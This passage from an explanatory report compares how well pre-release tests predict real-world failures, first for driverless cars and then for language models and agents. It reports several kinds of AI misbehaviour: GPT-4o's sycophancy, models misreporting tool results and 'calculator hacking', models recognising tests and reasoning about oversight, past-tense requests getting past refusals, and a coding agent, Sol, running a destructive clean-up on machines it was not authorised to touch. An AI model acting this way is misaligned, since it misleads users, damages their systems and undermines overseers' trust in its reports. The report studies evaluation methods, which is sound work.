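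Cruise's driverless cars had 32 such crashes in the San Francisco area, but the number of miles they drove there is missing. By a rough calculation, their crash rate would match Waymo's there if they had driven about 20 million miles, and the human rate if they had driven about 13 million. At 5 million miles, it would be more than twice the human rate.

Companies also operate their cars in different conditions. Roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less accounted for 88 percent of Cruise's driverless crashes and 48 percent of Waymo's. Nearly all of Cruise's crashes happened in 2023, while most of Waymo's happened in 2024, when the technology was a year older. In 2024, Chen and Shladover removed the difference in city by comparing driverless Waymo and Cruise cars, supervised cars and Uber drivers within San Francisco, but fleets in the same city can still drive on different streets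 at different hours.

Companies also describe their operations differently. Jang found that Waymo reports its driverless cars as having no operator, whereas Cruise reported a remote one. A researcher who selected only the crashes with no operator would get 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because companies collect any car that cannot continue driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A tow truck took away only the self-driving car in 791 crashes, and took away the other vehicle in 159.

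Researchers can compare rear-end crashes without mileage data by counting how often a company's cars rear-end another vehicle for each time they are rear-ended. For human drivers overall the ratio is 1, because every such crash has one striking car and one struck car. Jang found a ratio of 0.12 for driverless cars and 0.14 after excluding the largest operator, so the low ratio is not peculiar to one company. But the second figure has a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.45. The ratio would also fall if a company's cars braked abruptly and caused others to hit them.

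Even if crash rates were known exactly, it would be hard to rank the companies by how much they had tested, because simulated miles, test-track runs and supervised miles can't be meaningfully added together. Two or three companies are also too few to separate the effect of testing from that of better sensors, more money or more cautious managers.

### Whether testing is the reason

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the streets where both drive. Two analyses with different benchmarks support this, and the difference in crash rates is too large for the known biases to explain. Testing is not necessarily the reason, because replacing the driver with software eliminates drinking, texting and falling asleep at the wheel, and would do so with much less testing. Waymo also chooses where its cars go, equips them with sensors on all sides and can take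 them off the road quickly.

The supervised miles provide the best evidence that testing helped. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 cases in which a human operator took over and the simulation suggested that the vehicle would otherwise have collided. If Waymo had removed its operators at that point, some of those collisions would probably have happened. This shows how testing can prevent crashes, but not how many of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided were prevented by testing.

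Changes over time are less informative. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the fall could easily be due to chance. If the fall was real, experience on the road could explain it just as well as testing. Waymo's own figures combine all its software versions, so outsiders cannot check whether the versions it tested more did better.

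Comparing the cars with human drivers also cannot show which of the cars' failures were unexpected. That requires knowing what Waymo predicted, and Webb and colleagues wrote that the company keeps its specific scenarios and metrics private. Waymo estimates crash rates before a launch, and if it published those estimates, anyone could compare them with the actual rates.

Waymo's experience in newer cities gives some idea of what such a comparison might show. Its rates of injury crashes per million miles were 0.56 in Phoenix, 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. A forecast that Austin and Atlanta would fall in or near that range would have been about right, since their rates were 0.52 and 0.81. But Waymo's cars also drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and schools could not have anticipated that from an accurate forecast of crashes.

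## Evidence from language models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after the new version had done well in testing. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

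### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of check that the company used. It scored the model on fixed sets of questions, and expert staff talked to it. Safety tests mainly covered whether the model would help malicious users, but also included subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

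The scores for OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some experts thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's guidelines for its models discouraged such behaviour. OpenAI weighed the experts' impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

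The A/B test was about as close to field use as a test can be, because real users were making their own requests. Its weakness was that OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, even if its advice is bad.

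The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company tested the combined model but had no measure of sycophancy, so it could not see the effect.

The fourth premise, that results decide whether a system is released, held only partly, because people with the power to stop the release overrode a warning. The warning was vague, though, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its experts have had similar misgivings about models that turned out fine. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over poor behaviour even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good.

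### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, concluded that a general-purpose model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The report calls this kind of mismatch an "evaluation gap".

Testing can miss failures partly because many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut that would not work elsewhere. Benchmarks can also leave out what matters in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warm models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores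 were similar to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every request. In another study, models that had learned to refuse harmful requests sometimes complied when the user put the request in the past tense.

A medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions is weaker evidence of a gap between benchmark results and behaviour in use. Models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers, but even a very reliable model would give some bad answers in that many conversations. To measure the gap, researchers need to forecast how often a model will misbehave and then count how often it does.

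### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made this comparison for OpenAI, where they work. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models in the GPT-5 series. The method replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
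2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have another language model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The researchers delete the old answer and everything after it, and the new model answers instead. If it claims to have checked a timetable it never opened, the grader flags the reply, which the user never sees.

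The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI prohibits or treats as harmful, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. The team left out business customers, users who had not agreed to share their data, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold in those cases.

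#### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour was about 150 times as common as its rarest, so anyone who knew roughly which kinds were common would get a high correlation. The published rates for that model give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, GPT-5.2.

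A more useful test is whether the simulation predicts which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared it with hard prompts that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. These prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases (92 percent), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of changes this large.

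Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they could not predict any change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the hard prompts did slightly better, getting 9 of 14 cases right while the simulation got 8. The simulation's advantage is plausible but rests on few cases.

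Against the assumption of unchanged rates, the simulation showed no overall gain. Williams and colleagues scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by how probable it made the number of cases they later counted. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. These five behaviours give an idea of the range:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
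|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

All figures are cases per 100,000 replies. The first row shows the method's best result, where the rate tripled and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. The last row shows its worst result, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Compared with the previous model's rate, the forecast implied that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

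The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer does not know in advance which behaviours will change. For GPT-5.4, eight of the forecasts differed from the previous model's actual rate by at least a factor of 1.5. Five of those behaviours moved in the forecast direction, while the other three became more common although the simulation had forecast that they would become less common.

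The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The figures above come from the second set. The team could not have fitted these forecasts to the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. The original forecasts also failed to beat the no-change assumption, and their advantage over the hard prompts was small enough to be due to chance.

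#### Where the errors came from

To trace the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. This splits each error into two factors:

forecast rate / actual rate = (forecast rate / replay rate) × (replay rate / actual rate)

The first factor is the effect of using conversations that people had with the older model. The second measures how much the simulation differs from the real service, because the replay uses the same model and kind of conversations as that service. The two can cancel out, so a forecast may be accurate by chance.

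Most of the largest errors came from the second factor. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, and has since corrected this. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will do.

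Users' behaviour and OpenAI's adjustments still limit how long a forecast stays accurate. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. The team had sampled conversations from across each study period, which lasted from about four weeks to three months, and later concluded that using only the latest ones might have given better forecasts. Even the latest conversations cannot represent what people will ask once a new model can do something its predecessor could not.

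#### What the simulation misses

The simulation cannot detect rare failures, for the reasons given under the second premise. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For dangerous failures rarer than this, OpenAI still relies on other methods, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

Finding a new kind of failure takes more cases than measuring a known one. After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. It calculated that the audit would have caught any new kind that occurred in at least 1 in about 35,000 replies. This calculation assumes that the audit detects every new kind of misbehaviour that appears ten or more times. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit detected calculator hacking when the team ran it on a simulation of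 GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and OpenAI already knew about it.

The graders can also have blind spots. Because the same graders produce both the forecast and the later count, a grader that misses half the cases both times could make a forecast look perfect when the real rate is twice as high. The graders for deception rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

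A replay could probably have produced sycophantic answers from the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, since it would have used ordinary users' conversations. But the A/B test also used ordinary users' conversations. Someone would still have had to grade the answers for sycophancy, or the audit would have had to recognise sycophancy as a problem.

Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore also made forecasts using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. About 64 percent of the time, the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less. An independent auditor could use public conversations to roughly compare different companies' models, though the study tested this only on OpenAI's.

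### Tests that a model can recognise

Language models can often recognise when they are being tested, and they may then behave differently. The first premise can therefore fail even if the test questions are realistic, much as a learner may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. Bengio and colleagues reported that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

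Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by asking GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones. The clues in ordinary evaluations were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

They also looked for passages in which the model, unprompted, reasoned about how people were grading or overseeing it. These occurred in 0.12 percent of real conversations and in 0.84 to 76 percent of test transcripts, depending on the test.

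These figures do not measure how much the model's behaviour changed. A model that identifies a test when asked may not use that information otherwise, and a mathematics exam is still a fair measure of mathematics when the candidate knows it is an exam. Test recognition is a more serious problem for tests of honesty and obedience than for any others, because the tester wants to know how the model behaves when nothing suggests it is being checked.

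### Simulating tools and customers

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent, which can take actions such as editing files or sending network requests, because the simulation must supply the results of those actions. Giving an untested model access to live systems instead could cause the same harm that the test is meant to predict. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that tests OpenAI ran that July had effects outside the test environment.

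Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model judged which session in a pair was real and which was simulated. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The team had repeatedly adjusted the imitator to fool this judge, so a different judge might tell the sessions apart more often.

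The replays also stop after one reply, because simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in the team's early experiments. A developer who wants to test a whole conversation before release must also simulate the user.

#### Nubank's customer-service agents

The Brazilian digital bank Nubank does this for the agents that answer customers' questions about their cards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and live results for four versions of an agent that Nubank had already used. In the simulations, a language model played the customers, and the bank's tools returned invented results. The researchers graded 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each version on the same five criteria, including whether the agent checked the customer's details.

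The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and live scores was 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the simulation predicts live performance. A simpler simulator did much worse, ranking the best version in live use as the worst.

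The simulated customers also wrote too much. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89 percent of real conversations, but in only 22 percent of simulated ones. An agent that handles long explanations well may still fail when a customer types only a few words.

Nubank then used the simulation to develop a replacement agent. It tested a first version and four revisions, measuring how often each transferred a customer to a human unnecessarily. Three of the revisions were worse than the first version, with failure rates of 29 to 34 percent against 22 percent. The fourth was better, at 16 percent. In a live A/B test against the old agent, the share of customers who resolved their problem without a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent. Its satisfaction score, which can range from −100 to 100, was 36.7 points higher.

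Later, Nubank screened 29 configurations of other language models in over 16,000 simulated conversations. The configuration it chose raised the share of problems resolved without a human by another 8.8 percentage points in a live test, with no significant change in satisfaction.

These live results show that the agents Nubank chose were good, but not whether the rejected ones would have been worse or how well the bank would have done without simulation. The screening provides more direct evidence of prevention, because it caught failed tool calls and a model running without the software needed to interpret tool calls, both of which customers would have encountered. However, the simulation used imitation tools, so it could not reveal faults in the bank's own systems, such as a failure to send a replacement card that the agent had ordered.

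Other researchers have found that simulated users tend to make agents look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) calls this an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, the study compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks, and many of the simulators were too polite and forgiving.

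The error can also be larger for some groups. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with simulated users could therefore release an agent that serves some of its customers much worse than it expects.

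### From forecast to prevention

Forecasting a failure makes it less surprising, but prevents it only if someone acts on the forecast. OpenAI's recent releases show what it has done with its forecasts.

In April 2026 OpenAI used a simulation to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than its predecessor as a coding agent, nearly always in minor ways, and released the model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on the model's safety tests, called the simulation experimental and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. Nobody has been able to check the forecasts fairly, because OpenAI changed the simulation before measuring the actual rates.

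OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, would produce prohibited sexual content in 0.07 percent of replies, up from 0.05 percent, before other safeguards intervened. That is about 2,000 more such replies in every 10 million. OpenAI also forecast that Sol would more often overstep its instructions as a coding agent in ways users would strongly object to. Staff saw a similar increase when they used the model. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote machines. It could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

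OpenAI released Sol anyway, on the grounds that both problems were still rare, and advised people to supervise the model's work, particularly on long coding tasks. Good characterisation makes such warnings possible. A programmer who has been warned can keep backups and limit which machines the agent can reach, so that a fault OpenAI has not removed does less damage.

In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, produced about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as Sol had, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes in training. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results. Measurements like these can help developers decide what to fix and whether to release a model. OpenAI's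 summary of the simulation research says the method has informed such decisions, but it gives no example of a failure that the method prevented.

The rates in Williams and colleagues' study give no sign that testing alone was reducing failures. OpenAI had used the hard prompts in its launch decisions, but six of the nine kinds of prohibited content the prompts covered were more common in real use with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5. Users may have changed what they asked for, and the rates might have risen further without testing. To measure the effect of these tests, OpenAI would need to release similar models, some tested this way and some not.

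For now, the forecasts are most useful for choosing what to investigate before release. Their occasional large errors make them unsafe as the only basis for approval. If OpenAI had set a release limit of 20 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed with its forecast of 1.7, but its actual rate of 35.2 was above the limit.
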